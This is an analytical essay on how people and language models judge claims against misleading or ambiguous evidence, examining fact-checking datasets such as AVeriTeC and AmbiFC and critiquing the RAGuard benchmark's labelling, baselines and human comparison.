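# How people and language models judge claims against ambiguous or misleading evidence

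## Judging a claim when the evidence may mislead

Fact-checking means gathering evidence to decide whether a public claim is true. It began in newsrooms, where staff check articles before publication, and over the past twenty years it has also become a separate profession. Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact in the United States or Demagog in Poland check what politicians, news outlets and social media users have already published. Computer scientists have worked on automating fact-checking since the early 2010s. More recently, people have begun asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether claims are true. Many of these chatbots now search the web before they answer.

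Some search results are false, outdated, one-sided or off topic. Human checkers and language models still have to reach a verdict, and researchers can compare them by giving both the same claim and the same misleading document.

### How people check a claim

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents and found that, as earlier studies had described, they choose a claim, search for evidence, assign a verdict and write it up. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) divides automated fact-checking in nearly the same way, into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification. Between choosing a claim and writing up the verdict, a checker reads the claim, finds evidence, works out what it means for the claim, decides how far to trust the evidence, and gives a verdict.

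Claims can be harder to interpret than they seem. "Unemployment is rising" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a country and a period. That example comes from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims with evidence from the web, whose annotators first rewrote each claim so that it could stand alone. Some claims are hard to clarify this way. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes a patient with ADHD who wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some annotators took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, others took it to mean skipping menstruation altogether, and they also disagreed about the verdict.

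To find evidence, the AVeriTeC annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from web pages. Their search tool showed only pages published before the claim, because a later article might report the answer. Even so, in one part of the dataset about 6% of answers came from a fact-checking site. Finding useful evidence depended heavily on the questions. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos went through 20 claims by hand and found that their automated system's searches had returned useful evidence for nine. They estimated that searches using the human annotators' questions would have done so for 16.

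Careful readers often disagree about what a passage means for a claim. For *AmbiFC* (2021), several annotators labelled sections of Wikipedia pages as supporting a claim, refuting it or neutral. They agreed fully on 63,201 of these labelling tasks. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. So when readers disagree, it is usually about whether a passage settles anything, and much less often about whether it supports or refutes the claim.

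Good annotation schemes separate a source's reliability from whether its content settles the claim. The guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) have annotators record, for each snippet, whether the source is reliable and whether the snippet alone would be enough to verify the claim. A government statistics page can be reliable and still not settle the claim. An unreliable page can also be useful, because tracing a claim back to an untrustworthy site is an accepted way to debunk it. For that reason, AVeriTeC annotators could use sites from a list of known unreliable sources.

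When a checker finds nothing that directly refutes a claim, the verdict depends partly on a guess about what evidence they would have found if the claim were true, or if it were false. The AVeriTeC guidelines give two examples. For "Shakira is Canadian", annotators may choose "refuted", because so much is public about the singer that a Canadian connection would be known. For the claim that a Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence, they should choose "not enough evidence", because an earlier curfew might have left no trace online.

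### How a language model does it

The simplest way to use a language model as a fact-checker is to give it only the claim. Its verdict, called a zero-context answer, then draws only on what the model learned in training. The verdict can be wrong because the training data were wrong or old. It can also be right for poor reasons, since false claims in a dataset may just sound different from true ones. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the wording of claims, with no evidence or general knowledge. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about climate, it beat random guessing by 26.7 points on a 100-point score.

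Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to a language model's prompt. A retriever uses the claim as a query and ranks documents from a collection or the web, either by the words they share with the claim or by how similar their numerical representations are to the claim's. The system copies the few highest-ranked documents into the prompt, along with the claim and an instruction to judge it, and the model generates a verdict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes built on this principle.

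Plain RAG has fewer stages than the human procedure. After the search, the model interprets the evidence, decides how far to trust it and gives a verdict in a single response, unless the designer adds a separate check. The search stage has its own bias. Warren and colleagues point out that standard search engines rank pages by relevance, not by how well they help establish whether something is true. For example, a post that repeats a false rumour word for word is highly relevant to the rumour but doesn't help establish whether it is true.

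Retrieved documents can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues ran the same model with the same prompt, once with the claim alone and once with retrieved documents. On AVeriTeC, the documents raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by 21.6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 6.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. On ClimateCheck, they lowered it by 24.4 and 19.4 points. The claims in ClimateCheck are informal posts and the documents are scientific abstracts, so the two share few words and the search tends to miss the relevant abstracts. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, but a later closed frontier model also scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. When the researchers replaced the search results with documents that annotators had marked as the right ones, the Llama models scored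 14 to 22 points higher than with the retrieved documents, which suggests that much of the loss came from poor search results.

Bad search is only part of the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models on good evidence that the researchers had tampered with. In English, a Llama model judged 80% of claims correctly with the evidence intact. Its accuracy fell to about 56% when the researchers removed targeted parts of the evidence, and to about 22% when they made misleading edits of the same strength. The model would presumably have done better if it had ignored the edited text. In other settings, models do seem to ignore evidence. Adding it made a small or inconsistent difference for many of the models in *AfrIFact* (2026), a benchmark in African languages.

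### Kinds of evidence

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of evidence. Suppose Harwick's public library lent 81,000 books in 2022 and 90,000 in 2023, so the claim "Harwick's public library lent more books in 2023 than in 2022" is true. The library's annual report, with both totals, would be supporting evidence. A search might also return any of the following.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | Example for the Harwick claim |
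|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Material open to more than one reasonable reading, so that its bearing depends on context | A headline, "Library use up in 2023", where "use" could mean loans or visits |
| Misleading | Material that points towards the wrong verdict through framing, omission, a mismatch of time or subject, or falsehood | A resident's post, "Harwick has stopped reading", with correct figures for the children's section, where loans fell |
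| Conflicting | Two or more pieces of evidence that point towards different verdicts | The annual report shows a rise; a council paper that leaves out e-books shows a fall |
| Fabricated | Material that someone has invented or altered so that it contains a falsehood | A copy of the annual report with 90,000 changed to 70,000 |
| Unrelated | Material on the same topic with no bearing on the claim | An article about the library's new roof |

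These labels overlap. "Conflicting" describes a set of documents, while the other labels can apply to a single document, and the forged report creates a conflict when it appears alongside the real one. Fabrication is also an extreme form of misleading, but Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, which introduced the RAGuard benchmark, separate the two because the misleading documents they study arise naturally and usually contain some truth. They define "misleading" by a document's effect on a language model, so a post that would fool no human reader can still qualify. They also call a single document "conflicting" when it contradicts the correct answer, whereas Cattan and colleagues use the word for a disagreement between sources, as in the table.

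The right way to answer when sources disagree depends on why they disagree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the question of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 and another 1956, and both are correct because one is about the basketball player and the other about a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998, which is wrong. The right response reports the first two years, explains which man each belongs to, and leaves out the third. A system would therefore fail here if it always picked one answer or always reported all of them.

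Cattan and colleagues turn this into a scheme. When sources complement each other, the answer should combine them. When opinions or research findings conflict, it should describe the dispute neutrally. It should rely on the recent source when the others are out of date, and disregard a source that is false. Under this scheme, the two Harwick documents are complementary because each gives a correct count of a different thing, though a reader who doesn't notice the missing e-books will see a contradiction.

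The same researchers had experts sort the search results for 458 questions. They found 115 cases of complementary information, 115 of clashing opinions or findings, 62 of outdated information and only five of misinformation. They had picked questions likely to produce disagreement, so these counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches, but five is still surprisingly few. They think this is because search engines rank misleading pages lower. That ranking also helps explain why most researchers who test models against misinformation have created their own, typically by swapping a correct name or number for a wrong one. RAGuard uses Reddit posts instead.

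### When caution is the right answer

Datasets differ in the verdicts they allow, and a cautious reader's score depends on which verdicts are available. AVeriTeC has four. A claim is "supported" when the evidence and arguments bear it out and "refuted" when they contradict it. "Not enough evidence" applies when the evidence leaves some part of the claim open. "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers claims whose sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading. The guidelines' example of a misleading claim is "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. In the test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted, 25.5% are supported, 6.3% are conflicting or cherry-picked, and 6.2% lack enough evidence.

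RAGuard allows only two verdicts, "true" and "false". Its claims and reference verdicts come from PolitiFact, which rates statements on a six-point scale. Zeng and colleagues reduced this scale to two and left out the categories in between because they reasoned that a document can hardly mislead anyone about a half-true claim. In the prompt, they warn the model that the context may be irrelevant or incorrect and tell it to return a verdict regardless. They count any response other than "true" or "false" as an error.

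Suppose a reader receives the Harwick annual report and the council paper, and neither explains the gap between them. "The evidence conflicts" is a sensible reply. It is correct under AVeriTeC's scheme but wrong under RAGuard's rules, where only "true" counts as correct.

Zeng and colleagues say the contrast is between abstaining and deciding, and they call their own task stricter and closer to practical fact-checking. That is only partly fair to AVeriTeC, whose true abstention is "not enough evidence". Labeling Alice's boast as cherry-picking is a definite decision, and one that professional checkers make routinely, as PolitiFact's middle ratings show. The two datasets differ more sharply in what their labels describe. AVeriTeC's final verdicts rest on the evidence that the annotators collected. A second annotator, who has not seen the original fact-check, must reach the same verdict from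 that evidence alone, or the claim goes back for another round and may drop out. RAGuard's reference verdict stays the same whatever document the reader receives. AVeriTeC therefore tests whether a reader draws the right conclusion from a body of evidence, while RAGuard tests whether a reader gets to the truth even when the document points away from it, which may require knowledge that the document does not contain.

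Neither arrangement gives a fully reliable standard. When new annotators re-judged 100 AVeriTeC claims, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Usmanova and colleagues sampled model errors on four datasets and found that the line between "refuted" and "not enough information" was unclear in all of them. The conflict verdict has been especially hard for machines to predict. The classifier Schlichtkrull and colleagues built in 2023 scored only 0.15 out of 1 on it, even with the annotators' own evidence, compared with 0.74 for refuted claims. This was partly because a crude rule declared a conflict whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support the claim and another seemed to refute it, so harmless background information triggered the verdict.

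### People as the point of comparison

A misinformation-resistance task tests whether a reader keeps or reaches the correct verdict when shown misleading evidence. RAGuard is one, while AVeriTeC, which leaves room for doubt, mostly tests something else. A low score on such a task is hard to interpret by itself, because the documents might mislead any reader. Researchers therefore look for a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people, to compare with the model's score. The description of the group matters as much as its score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what conditions they worked under and how their test differed from the model's.

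In RAGuard, all eight models in the main comparison did worse with retrieved documents than without them, while four human readers did as well or better. The people may have known more about the subject, read more closely, or just given less weight to a stranger's post. It is unclear how far to trust the measured gap, because there were so few readers, the task forced a choice between two verdicts, and the misleading documents were selected for their effect on a model. A better study would have to measure more than the share of correct verdicts, which does not show whether a reader lacks the relevant knowledge, is cautious, or is easily led.

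## The RAGuard experiment and its human comparison

RAGuard pairs 2,648 claims that US presidential candidates made between 2000 and 2024 with 16,331 Reddit posts, or about six per claim. Zeng and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They expected the slant and selective framing of ordinary political argument to be harder for models to handle than artificially altered text.

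### How a post gets the label "misleading"

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to label the posts. They asked GPT-4 whether it agreed with each claim based on a given post, then compared its answer with PolitiFact's verdict. They labelled the post "supporting" if the two matched and "misleading" if they didn't. They labelled posts with no bearing on the claim "unrelated", which appears as "irrelevant" in the published files.

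A post therefore counts as "supporting" if it points towards the correct verdict, so a post that rebuts a false claim is supporting. In the Harwick example, the resident's post "Harwick has stopped reading" would probably make GPT-4 disagree with the true claim that loans rose and agree with the false claim that loans fell, so it would count as misleading for either claim.

GPT-4's verdict can differ from PolitiFact's for two reasons. The post may contradict the correct verdict, in which case GPT-4 has read it properly, because it was asked what followed from the post. Or GPT-4 may have misread a post that doesn't contradict the verdict. A person who gives the right verdict in the first case either distrusted the post or already knew the answer. In the second case, the person may just have read more carefully. Zeng and colleagues print examples of posts that models misread, so the second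 case does occur, but only checking the misleading posts by hand could show how many belong to each case.

### The labels on the first 100 claims

A preview of the RAGuard data gives some idea of what the misleading posts are like. It appears on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account UCSC-IRKM, and shows the first 100 claims in alphabetical order with the labels on their 628 posts. A hand count of those labels in a March 2025 copy gives these totals.

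| PolitiFact verdict | Claims | Supporting posts | Misleading posts | Irrelevant posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 42 | 81 | 311 |
| False | 33 | 54 | 4 | 136 |
| All | 100 | 96 | 85 | 447 |

Of the 85 misleading posts in the preview, 81 belong to true claims. Those 81 are spread across 34 claims, so one or two unusual claims don't account for the imbalance. The other four posts each belong to a different false claim. The preview covers less than 4% of the dataset, and alphabetical order puts claims that open with a number near the top, so the proportion may well differ in the rest, though such a large imbalance probably wouldn't disappear entirely.

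The typical misleading item in the preview pairs a politician's true statement with a post that left GPT-4 unconvinced of it. Only four posts had the effect people usually associate with misinformation, leading GPT-4 to accept a false claim. If the preview is representative, RAGuard's misleading condition mostly tests whether a reader can keep believing a true claim.

GPT-4's answers can be worked out from the labels, because a misleading post on a true claim and a supporting post on a false claim both mean that GPT-4 disagreed with the claim. It disagreed on 135 of the 181 relevant posts, including 81 of the 123 attached to true claims. One explanation is that Reddit users like to argue with politicians, so most relevant posts really are critical. Another is that GPT-4 withheld its agreement whenever a post failed to confirm the whole claim. In that case, some "misleading" posts contain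 nothing false and don't favor the wrong verdict. They only leave the claim unproven, and would be labeled "not enough evidence" in a scheme like AVeriTeC's.

Two claims about guns show how much a claim's verdict can affect the labels on its posts. One candidate said that a violent felon could buy a gun online with no background check, which RAGuard marks as true. Of that claim's ten posts, seven are labeled misleading and one supporting. Another said that anybody could buy any weapon, including machine guns, with hardly any regulation. RAGuard marks that claim as false, and eight of its nine posts are labeled supporting. The labels are nearly opposite because GPT-4 mostly disagreed with both claims, but only the first is marked as true.

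The published claims file also has no fields for the speaker or the date, which a human fact-checker would want. One claim in the preview, marked "true", is that Barack Obama had never visited Israel as president. He went in March 2013, so the claim can only have been true before then. A reader who remembers the visit, or who sees a post about it, has good reason to answer "false" but would be marked wrong. Two other claims put the number of veterans who kill themselves each day at 22 and at 20. Both are marked "true", presumably because they rest on figures from different years. AVeriTeC's annotators rewrote claims to fill this kind of gap. RAGuard's claims still have it, so some errors are hard to blame on the person or model that made them.

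### What happened to the models

The eight models in the main comparison date from 2024 to early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct verdict on 67.33% of claims without a document and 45.97% with misleading documents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 fell from 74.51% to 35.98%. Sampling error can't explain drops of 21 and 39 percentage points, since the full dataset contains roughly 2,200 misleading posts if the preview's proportions hold.

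Taken at face value, the figures also give a minimum for harmful flips, which are correct zero-context answers that become wrong after the model sees a document. A model may also correct some mistakes when it reads a document, so there are at least as many harmful flips as the net loss. For Claude 3.5, a net loss of 38.5 points out of 74.5 would mean that more than half of its correct answers flipped. For GPT-4o, the minimum would be nearly a third.

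That calculation assumes that the models would have scored 74.51% and 67.33% without documents on the claims that have misleading posts, which may not be true. The zero-context scores cover true and false claims from the whole set, but judging by the preview, almost all the misleading posts belong to true claims. A model that tends to answer "false" would score below its average on those claims even without seeing any Reddit posts.

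An imaginary model that, with no document, recognises 55% of true claims and 80% of false ones would score 67.5% on a set with equal numbers of each, almost exactly GPT-4o's figure. On a set in which 95% of the claims are true, it would score about 56%. If misleading documents then brought it down to 46%, the apparent loss would be 21 points, but the documents would have caused only 10 of them, and the other 11 would come from comparing two different sets of claims. It is not known whether GPT-4o also leans towards answering "false". If it leans towards "true" instead, the published comparison understates the harm. Anyone with the individual answers could find out how much harm the documents did by scoring each model's zero-context answers on the same claims that appear in the misleading condition.

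A bias toward one answer can look like skill in other tests too. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark that tests factual accuracy with and without retrieved documents, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 seemed unusually good at spotting questions with a false premise because both tended to give that label to any question. If the preview's proportions held in RAGuard's misleading condition, a reader who always answered "true" without reading anything would score about 95%, and one who always answered "false" would score about 5%.

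*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) provides separate evidence that misleading documents lower accuracy. It varied the proportion of misleading text in the documents given to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion rose, and it fell more for Llama. Both models also expressed more confidence in their wrong answers, noticeably so even when only part of the text was misleading. A mismatched baseline is a less plausible explanation for a steady decline like this than for a drop in a single before-and-after comparison. So misleading posts probably do lower accuracy, as RAGuard found, at least for models of that generation, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

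Nobody seems to have published a rerun of RAGuard on models released in 2026, and the closest evidence is mixed. In *IRB*, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, made fewer errors than other models and did much better when the search had returned the wrong documents. Models that could answer correctly without the documents tended to keep their answer, and models often declined to answer when the documents were irrelevant. But a document that lacks the answer is an easier test than a post that supports a wrong one, and declining to answer would score nothing in RAGuard. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that the 2025 scores apply to current models or that current models have overcome the problem.

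### Four readers and 64 claims

For the human comparison, four annotators judged 64 claims, each paired with one document. Thirty-six documents were supporting, 20 were misleading and eight were unrelated. The annotators first judged each claim alone, then saw the document and could keep or change their verdict. Zeng and colleagues report the accuracies only in a chart, where each annotator did at least as well with the documents as without. In their abstract, they make the slightly stronger claim that annotators "consistently perform better" with the documents.

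It isn't clear who the annotators were. The main text and the appendix describe them differently, and the NeurIPS checklist calls them team members. If they had worked on the dataset, they knew that posts could be misleading and may have remembered some of the claims or verdicts. The models' prompt did warn them about unreliable context, but a line in a prompt is a weak substitute for months on the project, if the annotators had that. Team members' results are also weak evidence of how ordinary readers would do.

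The bigger difficulty is that the human scores measure something different from the models' scores. The models' scores fell to 45.97% and 35.98% with misleading documents alone. The human scores are totals over 64 documents, more than half of them supporting, so gains from helpful documents can hide losses from misleading ones. The following figures are invented, but they use the study's actual mix of documents.

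| Type of document | Number | Correct before reading | Correct after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 36 | 24 | 33 |
| Misleading | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Unrelated | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 64 | 42 (66%) | 45 (70%) |

This invented reader improves overall and would fit comfortably among the four annotators, but accuracy on the misleading documents drops from 65% to 35%, as low as Claude 3.5. Such a drop is harder to see in the overall score of the human study, where supporting documents outnumbered misleading ones by almost two to one, than it would be in the preview, where the numbers are nearly equal. Nothing suggests that the real annotators behaved this way, but an overall score that rises or holds steady cannot rule it out. Their accuracy on the 20 misleading documents, before and after reading, would show whether they did.

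Even those figures would be imprecise. If an annotator judged 16 of the 20 posts correctly, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating a proportion from a small sample, would run from about 58% to 92%. That whole range is above GPT-4o's 46%, so 20 posts are enough to detect a large advantage. With 13 correct, the interval would run from about 43% to 82%, and the annotator might be no better than GPT-4o. Having more annotators read the same 20 posts would better show how people differ from one another, but not how they do on other posts.

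Small overall improvements are even weaker evidence. If the invented reader changed only the answers that the table implies, the documents corrected nine wrong answers and made six correct ones wrong. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split nine to six or more unevenly about 60% of the time.

The procedure also gave people an advantage that the models didn't have. Annotators had already answered before they saw the document, and people often like to stand by what they have just decided. The researchers gave the models the claim and the document together, in a fresh prompt that contained no earlier answer. They also told the models to output only the verdict, which left no room to work through the document first.

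A person who never changed an answer, or a model that ignored every document, would score the same before and after and would count as having held steady. An experiment meant to measure resistance to misleading evidence then can't distinguish stubbornness from judgment. The documents that should have persuaded people could separate the two, because a stubborn reader gains nothing from 36 supporting documents, while a discerning one corrects most of the mistakes they expose. The annotators who improved must have changed some answers for the better, but those who held steady may not have changed any.

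The imbalance between true and false claims also matters here. If the 20 misleading documents in the human study resembled those in the preview, about 19 of them accompanied true claims. An annotator inclined to believe specific-sounding statements by a presidential candidate would then look highly resistant to misinformation. The same inclination could lead the annotator to misjudge false claims, but most of those come with supporting documents, where a clear rebuttal would correct the mistake.

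### Documents chosen by a model's verdict

RAGuard's misleading posts are those that led one language model, GPT-4, to the wrong verdict. Choosing test items that one reader got wrong can make that reader score lower than another who judges claims equally well.

Suppose that 30% of a large set of posts mislead one reader, Ana, and 30% mislead another, Ben, and that the two groups of posts overlap only as much as chance would produce. If a test uses only the posts that misled Ana, she scores 0% by construction. Ben is misled by 30% of them, the same rate as in the full set, so he scores 70%. A test that used only the posts that misled Ben would reverse the scores.

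Cleo is also misled by 30% of the posts in the pile, but she tends to make the same mistakes as Ana. If *p* is the share of posts that mislead each reader and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of the posts misleading Ana that also mislead Cleo is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, that share is 65%, so Cleo scores 35% on those posts. She appears to be half as good as Ben, though the two do equally well over the whole pile.

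If Ana is GPT-4, Cleo is another language model and Ben is a person, the outcome looks much like the one Zeng and colleagues report. The model does badly on the misleading posts and the person does well, even though they are equally good at handling Reddit posts overall. The numbers are made up, so the example can't show that this happened. It does show that a low model score and a high human score on RAGuard's misleading posts are not, by themselves, evidence that people are better at resisting misleading evidence in general.

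Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in other kinds of test in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a filtering algorithm to remove easy examples from existing test sets. The algorithm uses an "adversary" model to identify the easy examples, and they tried 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for the other models too. In smaller experiments on two datasets that other researchers had built with a model in the loop, all the models again scored lower, but the adversary's score fell disproportionately. The extra difficulty was therefore partly real and partly specific to the model that had helped to choose the questions.

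GPT-4o's score fell much less than Claude 3.5's, although that pattern might suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o is more closely related to GPT-4. This is some evidence against the idea that RAGuard's misleading posts are tuned to weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o may not share many of GPT-4's mistakes.

The wording of the labelling prompt also weakens the objection. If GPT-4 usually read the posts correctly and reported that they contradicted a true claim, then Zeng and colleagues selected posts for their content, and GPT-4's weaknesses had little effect on the selection. The example with Ana applies in full only where GPT-4 misread the post. But a post that plainly contradicts the truth tests whether a reader trusts it. A human advantage on such posts would therefore be little evidence of better reading comprehension, since people may have already known the answer or distrusted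 Reddit.

Zeng and colleagues defend their labels with two pieces of evidence. GPT-4's labels had an agreement of 0.789 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.650 with those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also note that every model they tested scored below 50% on the misleading documents, so the posts evidently misled other models too.

This is good evidence that the labels don't just reflect one model's quirks. If the other models' mistakes had overlapped with GPT-4's only by chance, they should have scored about as well on these posts as on any others, as Ben did, but they did not. The agreement figures are slightly less impressive than they look, because most posts in the preview are irrelevant, and some of the agreement may be about whether a post is relevant to the claim, which is easier to judge than which way it points. Still, an agreement of 0.789 would be hard to reach if GPT-4 were labelling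 posts idiosyncratically.

The reply gives less support to the comparison with people. The labellers were all language models trained on similar text, and we would expect them to agree if they shared blind spots. In the example, Cleo's low score on the test built from Ana's mistakes doesn't make it fair to compare either of them with Ben on that test. The 50% floor also isn't meaningful if nearly all the claims with misleading posts are true. A model scoring below 50% would then have called more than half of those true claims false, which could be due to the posts, a general tendency to answer "false", or both.

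People played no part in selecting the misleading posts. If four people had labelled the posts by the same procedure, some of the posts now in the misleading set would have dropped out, and others that fooled the people but not GPT-4 would have replaced them. The models would probably have done better than people on those replacements.

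## Kinds of ambiguity that people resolve and models miss

Zeng and colleagues describe two patterns in the RAGuard posts that models misread. A model either treats a post's tone as factual support, or relies on a matching number or name and overlooks the context. Dividing the ambiguity into six narrower kinds is more useful, because a different cue resolves each kind. The table illustrates each kind using the true claim that Harwick's public library lent more books in 2023 than in 2022.

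| Kind | Invented example | Cue that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion read as fact | "Does anyone in Harwick still borrow books?" | The post asks a question and gives no figures |
| Different time period | "Harwick's library loans are down on last year", posted in 2021 | The date of the post |
| Different quantity or scope | "Harwick's DVD loans fell in 2023" | The word "DVD" |
| Different person or event | "Loans at the Harwick College library fell in 2023" | The full name of the library |
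| Partial truth under a contrary tone | "So they lent a few thousand more books. The place is still dying." | The admission that loans rose |
| Underspecified wording | "Harwick's library was quieter in 2023" | An explanation of whether "quieter" means fewer loans or fewer visits, if there is one |

RAGuard's examples can't show how common each kind of ambiguity is, because Zeng and colleagues chose them as illustrations and give no counts. The examples also reveal little about people. For the cases in the appendix diagram, the researchers print the answer they expected a person to give, not one they measured. The discussion of human readers in these cases therefore mostly describes what a careful person could do with the cue.

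### Opinions, numbers, names and tone

One Reddit user asked, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?" A model treated the question as proof of a claim about a tax rise. The question shows that someone finds their taxes high, but a person whose taxes had been high for twenty years could have asked it too. A careful reader would notice that the post gives no rate or date, and would barely change their view of the claim. The post is still weak evidence for the claim, because people presumably complain about tax more often after a rise.

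In another case, a model used a post that mentioned a cost of 300 million dollars to support a claim about 300 billion dollars. The amounts differ by a factor of a thousand, and the money was for different things. A reader who noticed either difference would have rejected the post as evidence, but the model seems to have matched only the number 300.

A mismatch in scope between evidence and a claim can be harder to spot. In one example, a post falsely compared California's job growth with the national average, and every system then rejected a true claim about jobs that it had accepted without the post. Zeng and colleagues think people would clearly see that the post is misleading. But readers who didn't notice that the comparison fails to address the claim would reject the post only if they knew it was false or distrusted it.

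Of these kinds of ambiguity, RAGuard offers the least evidence that models fail by confusing one person with another. GPT-4o received a document that used the same phrasing as a false claim but referred to Harris instead of Clinton, and it still judged the claim correctly. It also judged the claim correctly when given five documents that didn't belong to it. A name is an easy cue, though, and some references are less direct. *AmbiFC*, the dataset of claims and Wikipedia passages, includes the claim that Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office*. The passage says that he returned for a cameo in the series finale, so a reader has to know or work out that the finale belongs to season 9. Five annotators marked the claim as supported and two as refuted, which suggests that people don't always make the connection either.

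Tone can also hide a fact that supports the claim. In RAGuard's example, the claim is that 500,000 jobs were added, and a post complains about unemployment but concedes that "official job reports are reporting jobs added". A careful reader sees that the concession partly supports the claim, although it doesn't confirm the number. GPT-4o and Mistral, a small open model, judged the claim correctly, while other models followed the tone. One correct answer doesn't mean much, however, since Mistral had the lowest score of the eight main models on misleading posts overall.

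### A time-period case in full

A claim in RAGuard about job growth in the 2000s counts as true under PolitiFact's verdict. The search returned accurate but lower job figures for 2024, and the system judged the claim false. The figures don't contradict the claim, because they describe a different period.

A reader who handles this well works out which periods the claim and the document cover, and sees that they don't overlap. The reader then considers whether figures from one period are evidence about the other. A town's population in 2024 is a good guide to its population in 2023. But job growth swings between booms and recessions, so a figure for 2024 is almost no help in judging a claim about a year two decades earlier. The reader should therefore ignore the document and give the verdict they would have given without it.

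Noticing the dates keeps the document from misleading the reader, but that verdict may still be wrong if the reader doesn't know the job figures for the 2000s.

A model could fail here without misreading anything, because it may not know the dates, which RAGuard's prompt doesn't supply for either the claim or the document. It could also misread the evidence by comparing the job figures without comparing the years when both dates are in the text.

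Zeng and colleagues' description doesn't settle which of these happened. A simple test would be to add both dates to the prompt and rerun the model. If the error disappeared, the model had probably lacked information. If it persisted, the model failed to use the dates even though they were in the prompt.

The researchers place this example among documents they call a serious challenge even for human annotators, but elsewhere in the paper they say that people can typically resolve the misleading cases easily. Both statements may be true of different documents. In an easier example of the same kind, a true claim refers to 2010 and the document refers to "when COVID first began". Anyone who remembers roughly when the pandemic started can see that the two dates are about ten years apart. The model judged the claim correctly without the document but changed its answer when given it, while the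 human verdict stayed the same. Because the cues were in the text, this example is better evidence of a weakness in the model than the one about jobs, though it is still a single example.

Better instructions can remove some confusion about time. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a sentence about someone who is halfway to the subway when they decide to walk to work. Readers disagree about whether it contradicts the statement that the person wakes up early and decides to walk, depending on when they think the decision happened. Following an earlier classification, Jayaweera and Dorr attribute this sort of disagreement to the task's guidelines, which don't specify what time annotators should assume. RAGuard's readers could likewise have been given the date the candidate made each claim and told to judge it as of that day.

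### Underspecified wording

Sometimes the missing detail is in the claim itself. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. A reader who knows which country the claim is about can settle it at once. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the data behind *AmbiFC*, reports that for 15% of claims, one Wikipedia section supported the claim and another refuted it. This happened when the verdict depended on context such as place or time.

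Often nobody can supply the detail that would settle an ambiguous claim. The claims in *AmbiFC* are yes/no questions from a search engine that crowdworkers rewrote as statements. One is "You cannot have a skunk as a pet". According to the evidence, keeping skunks is legal in Britain. Five annotators chose "refuted", one "supported" and one "neutral". The five presumably read the claim as general, so that one exception refutes it. The annotator who chose "neutral" may have thought it was about somewhere else. Both readings are reasonable, and the annotators couldn't ask the person who typed the question what they meant.

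The 2024 version of the dataset has 10,722 claims, which the researchers paired with passages to make 51,369 items. Two annotators judged each passage, and three more joined them if either of the first two found that it supported or refuted the claim. To find out which wording was associated with disagreement, the researchers chose 384 items covering both rare and common combinations of verdicts. For each item, they recorded whether the verdict depended on something the text left unsaid, then compared this with how well the annotators had agreed.

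| What the verdict depended on | Example from the dataset | Associated fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A vague term | Whether people "can" use Gibraltar coins in the UK: are they able to, or does the law allow it? | 0.65 |
| A missing detail | Whether you can have a skunk as a pet, with no country given | 0.61 |
| A judgment of likelihood | Whether having six wisdom teeth is rare, given that most adults have four | 0.56 |
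| Something taken for granted | Whether the *Queen Anne's Revenge* was a real ship, given that divers recovered its cannons | 0.38 |
| A hint | Whether red-eared sliders, a kind of turtle, can live in the ocean, given that they spend winter in ponds and lakes | 0.30 |
| An unclear reference | Whether the "series finale" is part of season 9 | 0.30 |

The first three drops are large, since perfect agreement is 1. Agreement was also 0.22 lower for claims containing a negation, while the length of the claim or passage made no clear difference. Together, all these factors explained about 37% of the variation in agreement.

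This is stronger evidence than a few chosen examples, but it is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't make vague claims precise and ask people to judge them again. One author with linguistic training classified 364 of the 384 items alone, after a trial of 20 items in which two annotators agreed fairly well, at 0.67 on a similar scale.

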